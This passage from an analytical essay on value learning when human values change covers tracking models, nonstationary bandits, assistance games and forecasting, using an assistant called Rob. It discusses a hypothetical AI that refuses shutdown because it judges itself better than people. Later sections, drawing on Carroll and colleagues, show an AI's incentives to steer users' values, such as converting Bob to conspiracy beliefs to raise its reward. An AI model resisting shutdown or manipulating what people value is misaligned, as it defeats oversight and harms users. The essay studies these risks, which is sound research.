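This result is partly due to the bell curve, which gives almost no probability to a change as large as a religious conversion. Suppose instead that Rob is 99 percent sure the trip is worth 8 points to Alice, and gives a 1 percent chance that something in her life has changed and it is now worth −8. The variance of this belief is about 2.5, nearly the same as before, but proposing now gains 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 points. That is about a million times the gain under the bell curve, and well above the penalty for asking. A learner that expects values to change in rare, large jumps has reason to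 check even its confident choices, if it gives the jumps enough probability.

### What happens when Rob stops asking

The variance of 2.56 applies when Rob gets an answer every month. If it hears nothing, each month's step raises its variance by 1. The table shows the gain from proposing a trip after different lengths of silence, assuming Rob's estimate of the trip's value stays the same.

| Months since the last answer | Rob's variance | Gain if Rob expects 2 points | Gain if Rob expects 8 points |
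|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.08 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 5.56 | 0.26 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 11.56 | 0.58 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 21.56 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

After nine months of silence, checking on the trip that Rob expects to be worth 8 points is still not worth a penalty of 0.01, but in the tenth month it is. Without any news about Alice, even a clear choice eventually becomes doubtful, so Rob leaves clear choices unchecked only while news about her reaches it in some other way, such as from her monthly answers or from watching what she does.

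These figures understate the benefit of asking because they include only the benefit to the present decision. An answer also improves decisions over the next few months, so a learner that plans ahead would ask somewhat earlier.

Clear choices can also become close ones while answers keep coming. In the settled state, Rob's estimate typically moves about one point a month, up or down. If Rob expects a trip to be worth 8 points, that estimate has to fall by 4.6 before asking is worthwhile, which is a normal change over about twenty months.

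Both effects depend on the steps accumulating. Suppose instead that Alice's liking for the coast varies around a settled level of 8 points. Each month it moves a tenth of the way back to that level and then takes a new random step with variance 1. However long the silence lasts, the variance of Rob's estimate stays below about 5.3, and the gain from proposing the trip stays below about 0.0001. Rob would book trips to the coast for the rest of Alice's life without asking, and would be right to. The random-step model favours the argument because it assumes that nothing pulls Alice's values back.

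### A learner that does not expect change

So far Rob has known that Alice's values move, and by how much. Suppose instead that Rob believes θ is fixed, while her values still move with q = 1. It gives all her answers equal weight. After a hundred answers, it calculates a variance of 0.04, which implies a typical error of about 0.2 points. Its actual error is typically about 5.7 points, because it averages her answers over a hundred months, during which her liking has moved far from where it began.

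This learner is misspecified, and it stops asking on the same schedule as a learner whose target really is fixed. This is the learner the standard assistance game describes, since θ never changes during play. So changing human values do not by themselves keep a learner asking. The learner's model also has to allow for change, and the designers have to build that in or give the learner a way to discover that values change.

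Khodadadian proposes a method for a learner that knows neither the noise nor the rate of drift. The learner runs several trackers side by side, some quick to respond to new observations and some slow, and combines their predictions according to how well each has done. Its total error is at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of trackers. But to score the trackers, the learner needs an additional observation of the current target that is right on average. Rob would therefore need a second source of evidence about Alice, free of consistent bias, in addition to her ordinary answers.

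### Bandit problems with changing rewards

The tracking model assumes that answers arrive every month. Researchers use bandit problems to study whether a learner should keep giving up reward to gather evidence. In these problems, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine he plays. Each play therefore gives him both a payout and information, and trying a machine that looks worse costs money but may show that it has improved. Researchers measure a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it earns than some ideal player would.

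Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let every machine's average payout change at any time and in any pattern, as long as the total change stays within a variation budget V. They calculate the total by taking the largest change in any machine's average payout from each round to the next and adding these up. Their ideal player always knows which machine is currently best.

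When payouts are fixed, known strategies keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T. If payouts can change within a variation budget V, Besbes and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable worst-case regret with K machines is on the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K. For a million rounds and a small fixed budget, regret is then on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

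In the proof, an opponent divides the rounds into blocks and, for each block, picks one machine at random to pay slightly better than the rest. The difference is too small for the gambler to identify that machine reliably before the block ends. The opponent then picks again, so whatever the gambler has learned is useless.

Besbes and colleagues also give a strategy that comes close to this limit. The gambler runs a standard learning method for a set number of plays, then discards everything he has learned and starts again. For two machines, 5,000 plays and a budget of 3, their formula gives a restart about every 157 plays. Restarting more often would leave him too little data to tell the machines apart, while restarting less often would make him rely on data from before the latest changes.

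The strategy was tested on two simulated patterns with the same total change. In one, the payouts changed throughout, and in the other they changed only during the first third of the rounds. In both cases the strategy went on trying the worse machine, and in the second it kept restarting after the payouts had stopped changing. So a learner that allows for change may keep asking when nothing is changing, though without that allowance it may stop asking during a change.

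*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that a learner can reach the best possible order of regret by restarting, by using only a sliding window of recent data, or by giving old data steadily less weight. Rob's rule of keeping 61 percent of the old estimate each month is a version of the last method.

These results support the idea that a learner with a moving target should never stop gathering evidence. If total change is limited, the number of experimental plays in the strategy of Besbes and colleagues grows like T^(2/3), so they become a smaller share of all plays but never stop. If change continues at a steady rate, V and the regret both grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per round never falls to zero. This case includes payouts that follow Brownian motion, the continuous version of Rob's random steps.

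But persistent regret alone doesn't give the learner a reason to ask more. The gambler in the opponent's blocks loses because the information comes too late to use. If Alice's values changed faster than her answers could reveal them, asking would help Rob little, and the third and fourth premises would fail.

Experimenting in a bandit problem also differs from making a proposal. Rob's nearest equivalent to an experiment would be to book a trip that looks like the worse choice and see whether Alice complains. That would get him evidence from her without giving her a veto.

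### Assistance games in which preferences change

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies an assistance game in which the human's preferences can change from round to round. As in the standard game, only she sees them. In each of the T rounds, she acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

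They compare the total reward the human and assistant earn with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The human's policy specifies an action for each preference, and the assistant's policy specifies a response to each action. Because the best pair is hard to compute, they set the standard at 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of its reward. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in the long run unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

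By this measure, their algorithms have regret of order T^(3/4). If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a change of policy, the regret falls to order √T, the best possible. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it. In both cases the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, even though the preferences keep changing.

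This is compatible with the tracking results, in which the error never shrinks, because a learner can converge on how to read a person without ever converging on what she wants. A fixed pair of policies works like a language. Suppose Alice sends Rob a picture of a beach whenever she wants the coast and a picture of a hill whenever she wants the mountains. Her wishes may change every month while the meaning of the pictures stays the same. Rob can finish learning what the pictures mean, but it still has to look at the picture each month to know which she wants.

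This is probably the most favourable version of the argument, since the assistant becomes very good at its job and still depends on her. But the theorem does not show that the assistant would choose to consult her, because the rules of the game have her act first in every round and let the assistant observe her action without penalty. The assistant also learns the exact reward after each round, which is more feedback than most people would give. And the guarantee applies when both players follow the prescribed algorithms. The human's algorithm changes her way of signalling only rarely so that the assistant can keep up, and real people may not do this.

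The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins, though it can be any sequence at all and the assistant need not be able to predict any of it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why this is necessary. Suppose there are five possible preferences, the human has four signals, and the pair scores a point whenever the assistant names her preference correctly. The rarest preference comes up in at most a fifth of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other four, chosen in hindsight, would score in at least 80 percent of the rounds.

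Now suppose an opponent chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. For each signal, the assistant can name at most one preference more than half the time. Four signals can therefore cover at most four preferences, leaving a fifth that the pair gets right at most half the time, and the opponent chooses that one. However long the game runs, the pair scores in at most 50 percent of rounds, while the fixed code scores in at least 80 percent. Even 63 percent of the code's score is slightly more than the pair can score.

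The condition excludes every change that responds to what has happened between the person and the assistant. If Alice comes to love the sea because of a trip that Rob booked, or gives up flying after one of Rob's questions makes her think, her preferences were not settled before play began. Once an assistant has a large part in someone's life, the condition excludes many of the changes that move the learner's target, including any drift that the learner itself causes.

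The proof uses an extreme case, since people do not pick their preferences to defeat their assistants. It shows that no guarantee can cover every way in which preferences might respond to the assistant, but a learner might still keep up with milder responses, such as a taste for the coast that fades a little after each visit.

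## The reply that a capable model would predict the change

The argument for a learner that never stops asking works only if part of each change in a person's values is unpredictable. The reply is that a capable AI would learn how Alice's values change, predict what they will be, and act on the prediction without asking her. Sailors do the same with tides when they consult a tide table instead of measuring the depth before every voyage.

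### What a better model leaves to ask about

How much of a change in Alice's values Rob can foresee depends on Rob's model as well as on Alice. Her interest in a hobby may seem to Rob to fade randomly when it is fading at the usual rate for people her age, which a better model would let Rob predict.

The random-step example gives a rough idea of how much predicting the change would help. Suppose a better model lets Rob foresee most of each step, while the noise in Alice's answers and the 0.01-point penalty for each proposal stay the same.

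| Share of each step's variance that Rob foresees | Rob's variance just after an answer | Expected values at which a trip is worth proposing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | −3.4 to 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.58 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.20 | −0.7 to 0.7 |

Rob's uncertainty falls more slowly than the unforeseeable part of the drift, roughly as its square root, so a learner that foresees 99 percent of the drift still has some questions worth asking. But the reply still works if the unforeseeable part is too small to matter, even if it never vanishes. If each question subtracted 0.2 points, Rob would still propose some trips in the first row, where asking can gain up to 0.64 points, but none in the last row, where it can gain at most 0.18.

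The strongest form of the reply is that Alice's values will change all her life, but how they change is a fact about her that Rob can learn like any other. Rob would then converge on the pattern of change in her values. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum post, lists learning people's values as the easy step, because it is just a matter of knowing more about the world. LessWrong's wiki entry on *value learning* describes it as an unusual alignment technique that gets better as AI becomes more capable, which, if true, means the most capable learners would be the first to have no questions left to ask.

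### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to be moved in a known direction

In the train example, Rob gave an 80 percent probability to Alice caring mostly about price. Suppose it is about to see her choose another seat. Price-minded people pick the cheap seat 80 percent of the time and comfort-minded people 20 percent, so Rob expects her to pick it with probability 0.68. If she does, Rob's probability that she cares mostly about price will rise to about 94 percent, and if she doesn't, it will fall to 50 percent. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80, the same probability Rob started with.

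If Rob could foresee that its credence in a hypothesis would rise, it should already have raised it. Yudkowsky derives this rule from the laws of probability in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Shah relied on it when he said that a constant target keeps Rob from rigging what it learns.

The same arithmetic limits how far a belief can move in total. One measure of Rob's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.80. On average, the squared movements of a Bayesian's belief add up to exactly the uncertainty it loses. Alice's next choice produces an average squared movement of 0.042 and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.118. Rob's uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the movements of his belief must eventually shrink toward zero. Mathematicians call a belief whose expected change is always zero a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses this property to guarantee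 that a language model's successive beliefs approach a limit.

Yudkowsky states his result for a fixed proposition, but "what Alice values now" refers to a different month each time Rob estimates it. If Rob knows that her liking for the coast rises by 0.1 points a month, it expects next month's estimate of her present liking to be 0.1 higher than this month's. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's result. Her liking next December, however, is a single fact, so Rob can expect its forecast of that to change, but not in a known direction. The reply works by replacing a changing target, Alice's present values, with a fixed one, the law by which they change. Beliefs about a fixed target eventually settle.

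The switch assumes that Rob discovers the answer without helping to determine it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever that parent says. If the parents are sure to agree, the child can learn which career they both favour by asking either one. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses her own career by choosing whom to ask, so she has nothing to learn. The paper proves that when the environment alone settles the answer, the learner's average estimate is a martingale, whatever the learner does.

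### A target that rises steadily

Suppose Alice's liking for the coast starts near zero and rises by exactly 0.1 points a month. Her monthly answers have a noise variance of 4, as before, so a single answer is typically off by 2 points. The change is fully predictable in principle, but Rob does not know the starting level or the rate at first.

If Rob fits a straight line to the answers, the variance of its estimate of her present liking after n answers is

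2r(2n − 1) / (n(n + 1)), where r = 4.

After 100 answers this is 0.158, which gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about 0.4. That is twice the standard error for a target that Rob knew to be fixed, but it keeps shrinking with more answers. Rob also knows the monthly rise to within about 0.007 points. If it then asked nothing for another 100 months, its forecast would typically be off by about 1.05 points, while the learner with the random-step target would be off by about 10 over the same gap. The reply is strongest in this case, because Rob is right to stop asking even though Alice keeps changing.

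Suppose Rob again assumes that her liking never changes. It averages all the answers, so its estimate reflects how much she liked the coast around the middle of the period. After 100 answers, the estimate is about 5.05, which is 4.95 points below the true value of 10, yet Rob reports a standard error of 0.2.

| Answers | Standard error when Rob fits a trend | Standard error that Rob reports when it assumes no change | Its actual lag when it assumes no change |
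|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.95 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 19.95 |

Assuming that values don't change is mistaken, but it gives better estimates at first. After ten answers, Rob's total error is typically about 0.8 points if it assumes no change and 1.2 if it fits a trend, so a designer who tested both on short records would choose the wrong one. After that, if Rob assumes no change, each answer makes it more confident while its estimate moves further from the person's current values.

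The error also affects what Rob does. Suppose a trip to the mountains is always worth 7 points to Alice. After 100 answers, Rob's estimate for the coast is almost ten standard errors below the value of the mountains. Rob books the mountains every time and expects no gain from proposing the coast, which Alice would prefer by 3 points. Rob has converged on a wrong value, and this convergence stops it from asking the question that would correct the error.

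### The wrong law of change

A learner that expects change can make a subtler version of this mistake. Suppose Alice's liking rises for 100 months as before and then levels off at 10. The straight-line learner is right until then, but its model doesn't allow for a plateau. If it stopped asking at month 100, its forecast for month 150 would be 15, with a standard error of 0.7, which is 5 points too high. The next table shows what happens if Rob keeps asking under each of three models. The last is the tracker for random steps, which doesn't predict the direction of change.

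| Rob's model of Alice's liking | Average error at month 100 | Average error at month 150 | Standard error that Rob reports at month 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 4.95 too low | 3.30 too low | 0.16 |
| It follows a straight line | None | 2.19 too high | 0.32 |
| It takes unpredictable steps | 0.16 too low | None | 1.25 |

The tracker never does as well as the correct law. Its estimates are typically off by about a point because it relies on recent answers. But it recovers within months when the pattern breaks, and it is the only one of the three models that still gives Rob good reason to ask Alice about trips worth 2 or 3 points to her. If Rob were unsure which model was right, it would be wise to mix them. So doubt about the law governing Alice's values is a second source of lasting questions, besides the unforeseeable steps in those values.

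A defender of the reply can say that this doubt is also about a fixed fact and will eventually be resolved. If the law itself changes, some higher law governs that change, and at some level there must be a law that stays the same. This is probably true, since Alice is part of the physical world, but it has the same weakness as the claim that people have some abstract value that never changes. Knowing the laws of physics would not help Rob predict when Alice will tire of the beach. Rob has to learn a law that does help, and a law at that level can still turn out to be wrong.

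Researchers have built both kinds of learner. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the machine learns a law by which a person moves between moods, each with its own reward function. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) assumes only a limit on how much preferences change, and trains a language model on dated comparisons to suit people's current preferences. There is some evidence that an approximately correct law is enough. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) studies people who are still learning what they like. Treating their behaviour as stationary made the machine's inferences worse, but modelling them as learners was mostly enough, even when the machine got the details of their learning wrong.

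Prediction has a worse record where nobody knows what kind of law applies. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time. They then compared AI systems that extrapolated the shifts in values with systems that simply followed the latest values. Either plain following or a more elaborate extrapolation always beat the simplest extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and their stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited degree. Skilled forecasters face the same difficulty. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) cites a finding by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson that much of the odd behaviour of professional forecasts comes from forecasters not knowing the true model of the economy.

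A law can also be wrong because it lacks a concept. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant that learned to get people's consent when consent meant explicit approval. It then becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and people start to distinguish approval from approval free of manipulation. No forecast in the old terms could have described this change, which the assistant's own presence caused. Spizzirri argues that new preference data would not help, because people would express it in the old terms. That seems too strong, since people draw the new distinction themselves and can tell the assistant about it. His claim that a specification fails when it stops updating is easier to defend, and it counts against a learner whose list of possible laws is fixed.

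### Signs that the law is wrong

If a learner's model is good, each new answer should be as likely to fall above its forecast as below it, so the chance of ten answers in a row falling above would be 1 in 1,024. When Rob assumes no change and Alice's liking rises by 0.1 a month, the chance that all of answers 91 to 100 exceed Rob's forecasts is about 91 percent. The errors are less one-sided for the straight-line learner after the plateau. At month 150, its forecast is too high about 87 percent of the time.

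Under Bayes' rule alone, a learner that gives zero probability to change will treat a run of ten high answers as bad luck. To detect the change, it needs either some prior probability on other laws or a separate check on its forecasts. Designers can also keep the learner from becoming certain, but this limits what it learns when its model is good. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example with two possible states of the world. In the true state, a signal is heads two thirds of the time, but the agent believes the chance of heads is one in ten in that state and nine in ten in the other. Under Bayes' rule, the agent becomes certain of the wrong state. Under a more hesitant rule, it ends up giving the true state a probability of 7/24. If the agent had correctly believed that heads was more likely in the true state, it would have become certain of that state under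 Bayes' rule but reached a probability of only 17/24 under the hesitant rule.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports a related check on language models. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and the acceptance of academic papers. A second model scored how strongly each answer supported a claim at the start and end of the reasoning. A sound Bayesian's starting belief would not predict the direction of the change, but the models' starting beliefs often did. The models tended to move further towards whatever they already favoured, and those that did this more also made less accurate forecasts. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind today's strongest, and the test measures only the beliefs that a model expresses. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a model that knows a great deal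 will also update well.

The test can wrongly flag a sound learner when the target moves. Suppose Alice's liking for the coast drifts back towards a settled level by a tenth of the gap each month. A learner that forecasts this correctly will revise its estimate of her present liking in a predictable direction and score −0.1, which normally indicates overreaction. Avoiding this error would require testing its beliefs about her liking on a fixed date. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes another false alarm. If the experimenter measures a sound learner's beliefs with random error, the score again falls below zero. If the beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the measurement error has a variance of 0.01, the score tends towards −0.2.

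A learner's failure to settle may also be a sign that the law it assumes is wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes learners whose beliefs cycle because their beliefs determine their actions, and their actions determine which evidence they see.

A learner can see these signs only in the answers to its questions. If it trusts its forecasts and stops asking, it gets no surprises, one-sided or otherwise. So even a confident learner has a reason to ask occasionally, though it will give that reason weight only if it assigns some probability to being wrong about the law.

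### Whether the fault lies in the prior

If a wrong law does the damage, whether the learner is still uncertain may matter little. Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a forum post on fully updated deference. In the standard example, an AI with three hypotheses about human values refuses shutdown because it expects to do better than people whichever one is true. Vendrov argues that if the AI is right, shutdown would be bad by people's own standard, and its refusal serves them. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, which the example builds in by assigning zero probability to what people actually value.

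He thinks any supporter of value learning would agree that the prior must include the truth. Such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract, as one that covers every possible computer program, but computing with it might be hopeless. He also sees a real problem in competition, which may favour AI systems that act effectively over systems that work to form accurate beliefs. In his view, fully updated deference is a mixture of these two difficulties rather than a separate obstacle.

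Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument is aimed at people who hoped uncertainty would spare them from writing down a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. That hope fails, so someone still has to write one. Many researchers expect this to be very difficult, and they were interested in correctable AI because it might let them avoid it. They are mostly resigned to a wrong prior, or to data that cannot settle what people value, so they object when Vendrov sets those problems aside. Vendrov answered that the remaining disagreement might be about how best to teach the subject. Christiano also reported that Russell had told him the problem may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the current best account of human values is always good enough.

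Both points carry over to changing values. A prior over programs includes programs that describe changing values, so Vendrov's answer covers most laws of change, but Christiano's requirement becomes harder to meet. Suppose Alice's answers about the coast fall by 2 points over a year. She may like the coast less, or she may like it as much as ever but be so tired of the question that she now answers 2 points too low. Rob can write a law for each explanation, and the two laws will predict exactly the same answers from then on, so no run of one-sided errors will tell them apart. Rob could watch her at the beach, but it would need a further assumption about how enjoyment shows in behaviour.

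A better model of Alice will predict her answers, choices and vetoes more accurately, but it won't necessarily get better at distinguishing changes in what she values from errors, moods or fatigue. If the learner's rule for telling them apart is wrong, a more capable model will more accurately predict something other than her values. This weakens the claim that the unforeseeable part of the change shrinks as the model improves.

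### Forecasting a person's reflection

Suppose Alice spends ten years thinking about whether it is wrong to eat meat. Each step of her thinking builds on the last, and a model may have no way to predict her conclusion without working through every step itself.

This does not give Rob a reason to ask her, because Rob could go through the steps itself, and faster. The case of Sartre's young man gives Rob little reason either. His commitments left the choice open, but his mood, his memories and the state of his brain that morning may have settled it, and a capable model could use those too.

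A more serious difficulty is that small errors may grow. Suppose the error in Rob's picture of Alice doubles with every six months of her thinking that Rob simulates. An initial error of 0.01 points then reaches a whole point after about three years and four months. Even if Rob's initial picture were a thousand times more accurate, the error would take only about five years longer to reach a point. Nobody has shown that people's reflection behaves this way, and only data on how people change can settle whether it does.

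The defender's best answer is that Rob doesn't need to see ten years ahead, only until it next looks at her. This is a good answer, but the defender has to concede that Rob has not finished learning about her present values, since it must keep looking. Rob has only stopped needing to ask her questions, and it may never propose anything.

### Choices that count because the person made them

A pollster who could predict a voter's ballot perfectly would have no right to fill it in for her. Some of Alice's choices may likewise matter because she made them. The forum post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that an AI might predict your decisions better than you can and still be unable to make them for you. If you wait for the AI's prediction and then follow it, you have made no decision for it to predict.

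The usual answer is that a value learner can include the value of choosing in its estimate. Suppose choosing her own trips is worth 1 point to Alice, on top of the trip. Rob should then propose a trip even when it is certain of her answer, because asking subtracts only 0.01 points. It would keep asking after it had converged, but its reason for asking would apply equally to someone whose values never changed.

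Rob's reason to ask Alice can also be outweighed. If he thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that she will mistakenly refuse a trip worth 8 points, the expected loss is more than the one point she gains by choosing, and he will book without asking. People who think her choice settles the matter, even when it is a mistake, would reject this calculation. They would want a rule that limits what the learner may do, which is a different design from one that maximises expected utility.

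### Forecasts that the person hears

Suppose Alice dislikes being predictable so much that if Rob tells her she will give up meat within a year, she keeps eating it, and if he tells her she won't, she gives it up. Any yes-or-no forecast she hears from him about this will be wrong, however well he knows her.

A forecast stated as a probability can avoid this. Let f(x) be the chance that Alice gives up meat after Rob tells her the chance is x. The forecast is accurate if f(x) = x. If Alice is contrary and f(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, the accurate forecast is 0.5. At least one accurate forecast exists whenever f is continuous, because its graph from x = 0 to x = 1 must meet the line y = x. But a forecast of 50 percent is of little use to Rob in deciding what to order for dinner next year.

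Rob could instead keep its forecasts to itself, so Alice has nothing to defy. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but the forecasts are hard to keep secret over time because Rob also acts on them. When vegetarian meals start to arrive, Alice can tell what Rob has predicted.

Rob has the opposite problem if Alice tends to believe it, because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. This equals x at 0, 0.5 and 1, so if Rob says that she will certainly give up meat, she will, and if it says that she certainly won't, she won't. A commenter on the forum post points out that a superintelligence made to show people its predictions could search for one that comes true because they see it. Even with a perfect model of how Alice responds, Rob has to choose among the correct forecasts, and her values a year from now will depend on the choice.

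## The reply that the learner would steer the change

Critics can reply that when Alice's values change, Rob can steer the change as well as learn from it. The argument for a moving target treats Rob as only observing Alice and asking her questions, but an assistant that books her trips, chooses her news and talks to her every day will cause some of the change itself. Giving her a forecast that comes true because she hears it is one of many ways Rob can affect what she comes to value. If Rob scores well when Alice is satisfied, it may score better by changing what satisfies her. Even if she answered its questions honestly all her life, her answers might describe values that Rob had produced.

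### Three ways in which steering could pay

An AI can steer a person toward values that are easier to satisfy, a problem that Russell lists as open for his own approach, and it can do so without persuasion. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI and a person playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person wants a high score, but she also has a favourite job. At first she enjoys only carrying plates, which gives her one point of enjoyment per soup. Carrying onions makes her like that job more, and if she came to like only onions, she would get three points per soup. An AI that adds up her enjoyment therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until she gives up, carries onions and comes to sincerely prefer them.

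Steering can also make a person easier to predict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Krueger and others for the worry that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to do this. Whether a learner benefits depends on its task. Suppose Rob sets the heating in Alice's house each month before hearing from her, and its loss is the square of the gap between its setting and her ideal temperature. If her ideal temperature takes random monthly steps with variance 1, and her monthly answers have a noise variance of 4, Rob's average loss is 2.56 a month. If Rob got her into a routine that cut the variance of the steps to 0.01, its average loss would fall to about 0.2.

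The same routine would not help Rob book trips. Suppose Rob proposes a trip he expects to be worth zero, and Alice accepts only if she would like it. The average result is 0.64 points when the variance of his estimate is 2.56, but only 0.18 when it is 0.2. When Alice's wishes vary more, Rob has more to gain by asking. So a learner that loses points by missing a target gains from making her predictable, while one that makes offers she can refuse may gain from letting her wishes vary.

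Finally, steering can keep a person's values from changing. Suppose the AI in the cooking game judges everything by the person's original love of plates. If she dropped an onion into a pot, she would start to like onions and want to divide the work differently. The AI therefore has a reason to stop her from dropping one, even when an onion in the pot would raise the score.

### A model of values that the AI can change

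In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the world is in some state at each step, an agent acts, and the action earns a reward and affects the next state. One reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence the change. It has five parts:

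- a set of states of the world
- a set of values for θ, which stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she judges events
- a set of actions for the AI
- a rule giving the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, given the present ones and the AI's action
- a reward function for each θ

Two values of θ can give the same event different scores, and the model does not specify which score to use, so someone has to choose an objective. One natural choice is to score each step by the person's reward function at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

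Their main example of what can go wrong is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the AI then leaves him alone. The original Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the converted Bob scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. The table shows the total real-time reward of two policies.

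| Number of steps that the AI plans for | Never expose Bob | Expose Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy is to expose Bob every time, because he dislikes the first exposure but enjoys every one after it.

Whether the AI influenced Bob depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues define the natural reward evolution as the probabilities of the paths a person's reward function could take if the AI never acted. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. Bob would stay as he is if the AI never acted. At horizons above two, every optimal policy for real-time reward converts him, so real-time reward creates an influence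 incentive at those horizons.

This definition does not involve intent. If an objective rewarded an AI only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happened to change people, the objective would create an influence incentive. The definition also requires specifying a policy of doing nothing, which may be hard for an assistant that someone has used for ten years.

Even if Bob objected more strongly and scored the first exposure at −10,000, exposing him would still give a higher total than leaving him alone at any horizon of 113 steps or more. The AI also does not need to be sure that exposure would convert him. Suppose the chance is only 1 percent, and the AI can try once and stop if it fails. The attempt loses 110 points compared with leaving Bob alone, and success gains 90 points at every later step, so the attempt has the higher expected total at any horizon of 124 steps or more.

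Asking Bob first would not help either. He would refuse, and in the off-switch game the AI would learn from a refusal that the action was bad by the standard it was using. Here it would learn only that the present Bob dislikes exposure, which it has already taken into account. Once the AI has converted him, he will approve every exposure it proposes.

Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from these numbers that the AI is right to convert Bob requires two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute: that a person's satisfaction can be added up over time, and that its strength can be compared before and after a change. Letting the original Bob's objection grow with the horizon might protect him, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the escalation would never end.

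Carroll and colleagues also give a case with the same numbers as Bob's that most people judge differently. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has done so she is glad and wants more nudges. So an influence incentive is not always bad, and the mathematics alone cannot distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or can be too cautious to be useful.

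For the moving-target argument, it matters more that the incentive arises at all. Allowing θ to change was supposed to keep the learner asking, but it also lets the learner's actions change θ. If the learner's objective is to satisfy the values Alice has at each moment, it has a reason to steer her whenever it could lead her to values that are easier to satisfy.

### Why changing the planning horizon does not remove the incentive

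Carroll and colleagues prove that the Bob problem is quite general. Their first theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions, no randomness, and an action that changes the person permanently. It compares the long-run average reward per step that the AI could earn after changing the person, as judged by the changed person, with the best average it could earn without ever changing her, as judged by the unchanged person. If the first is higher by any fixed margin, then at a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person, because the reward lost in making the change is finite while the margin adds up at every step.

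The condition is easy to meet, since it requires only a reachable frame of mind in which the person would be more pleased on average than she could be as she is now. If she currently objects to entering it, the learner needs a longer planning horizon before it has an incentive to steer her there, but the incentive still appears once the horizon is long enough.

This suggests building systems that plan only a step or two ahead, but short horizons also create incentives to influence people. In another example, a recommender system can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more immediately but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations earn less. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait for a user who is not yet disillusioned. A system with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss and avoids clickbait until the last step, when no later recommendations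 remain. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

| Effect of lengthening the horizon | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can carry out slower kinds of influence | Teaching a complex idea | More kinds of influence become possible |
| An early cost has time to pay off | Bob and the conspiracy theories | Influence becomes worthwhile |
| Later harm enters the total | Clickbait | Influence stops being worthwhile |

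Shortening the horizon reverses all three effects. A designer who knew which kind of influence was likely in a product could choose a horizon to suit it. But an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life would face every kind, so no single horizon would be safe.

### Serving the values that the learner first recorded

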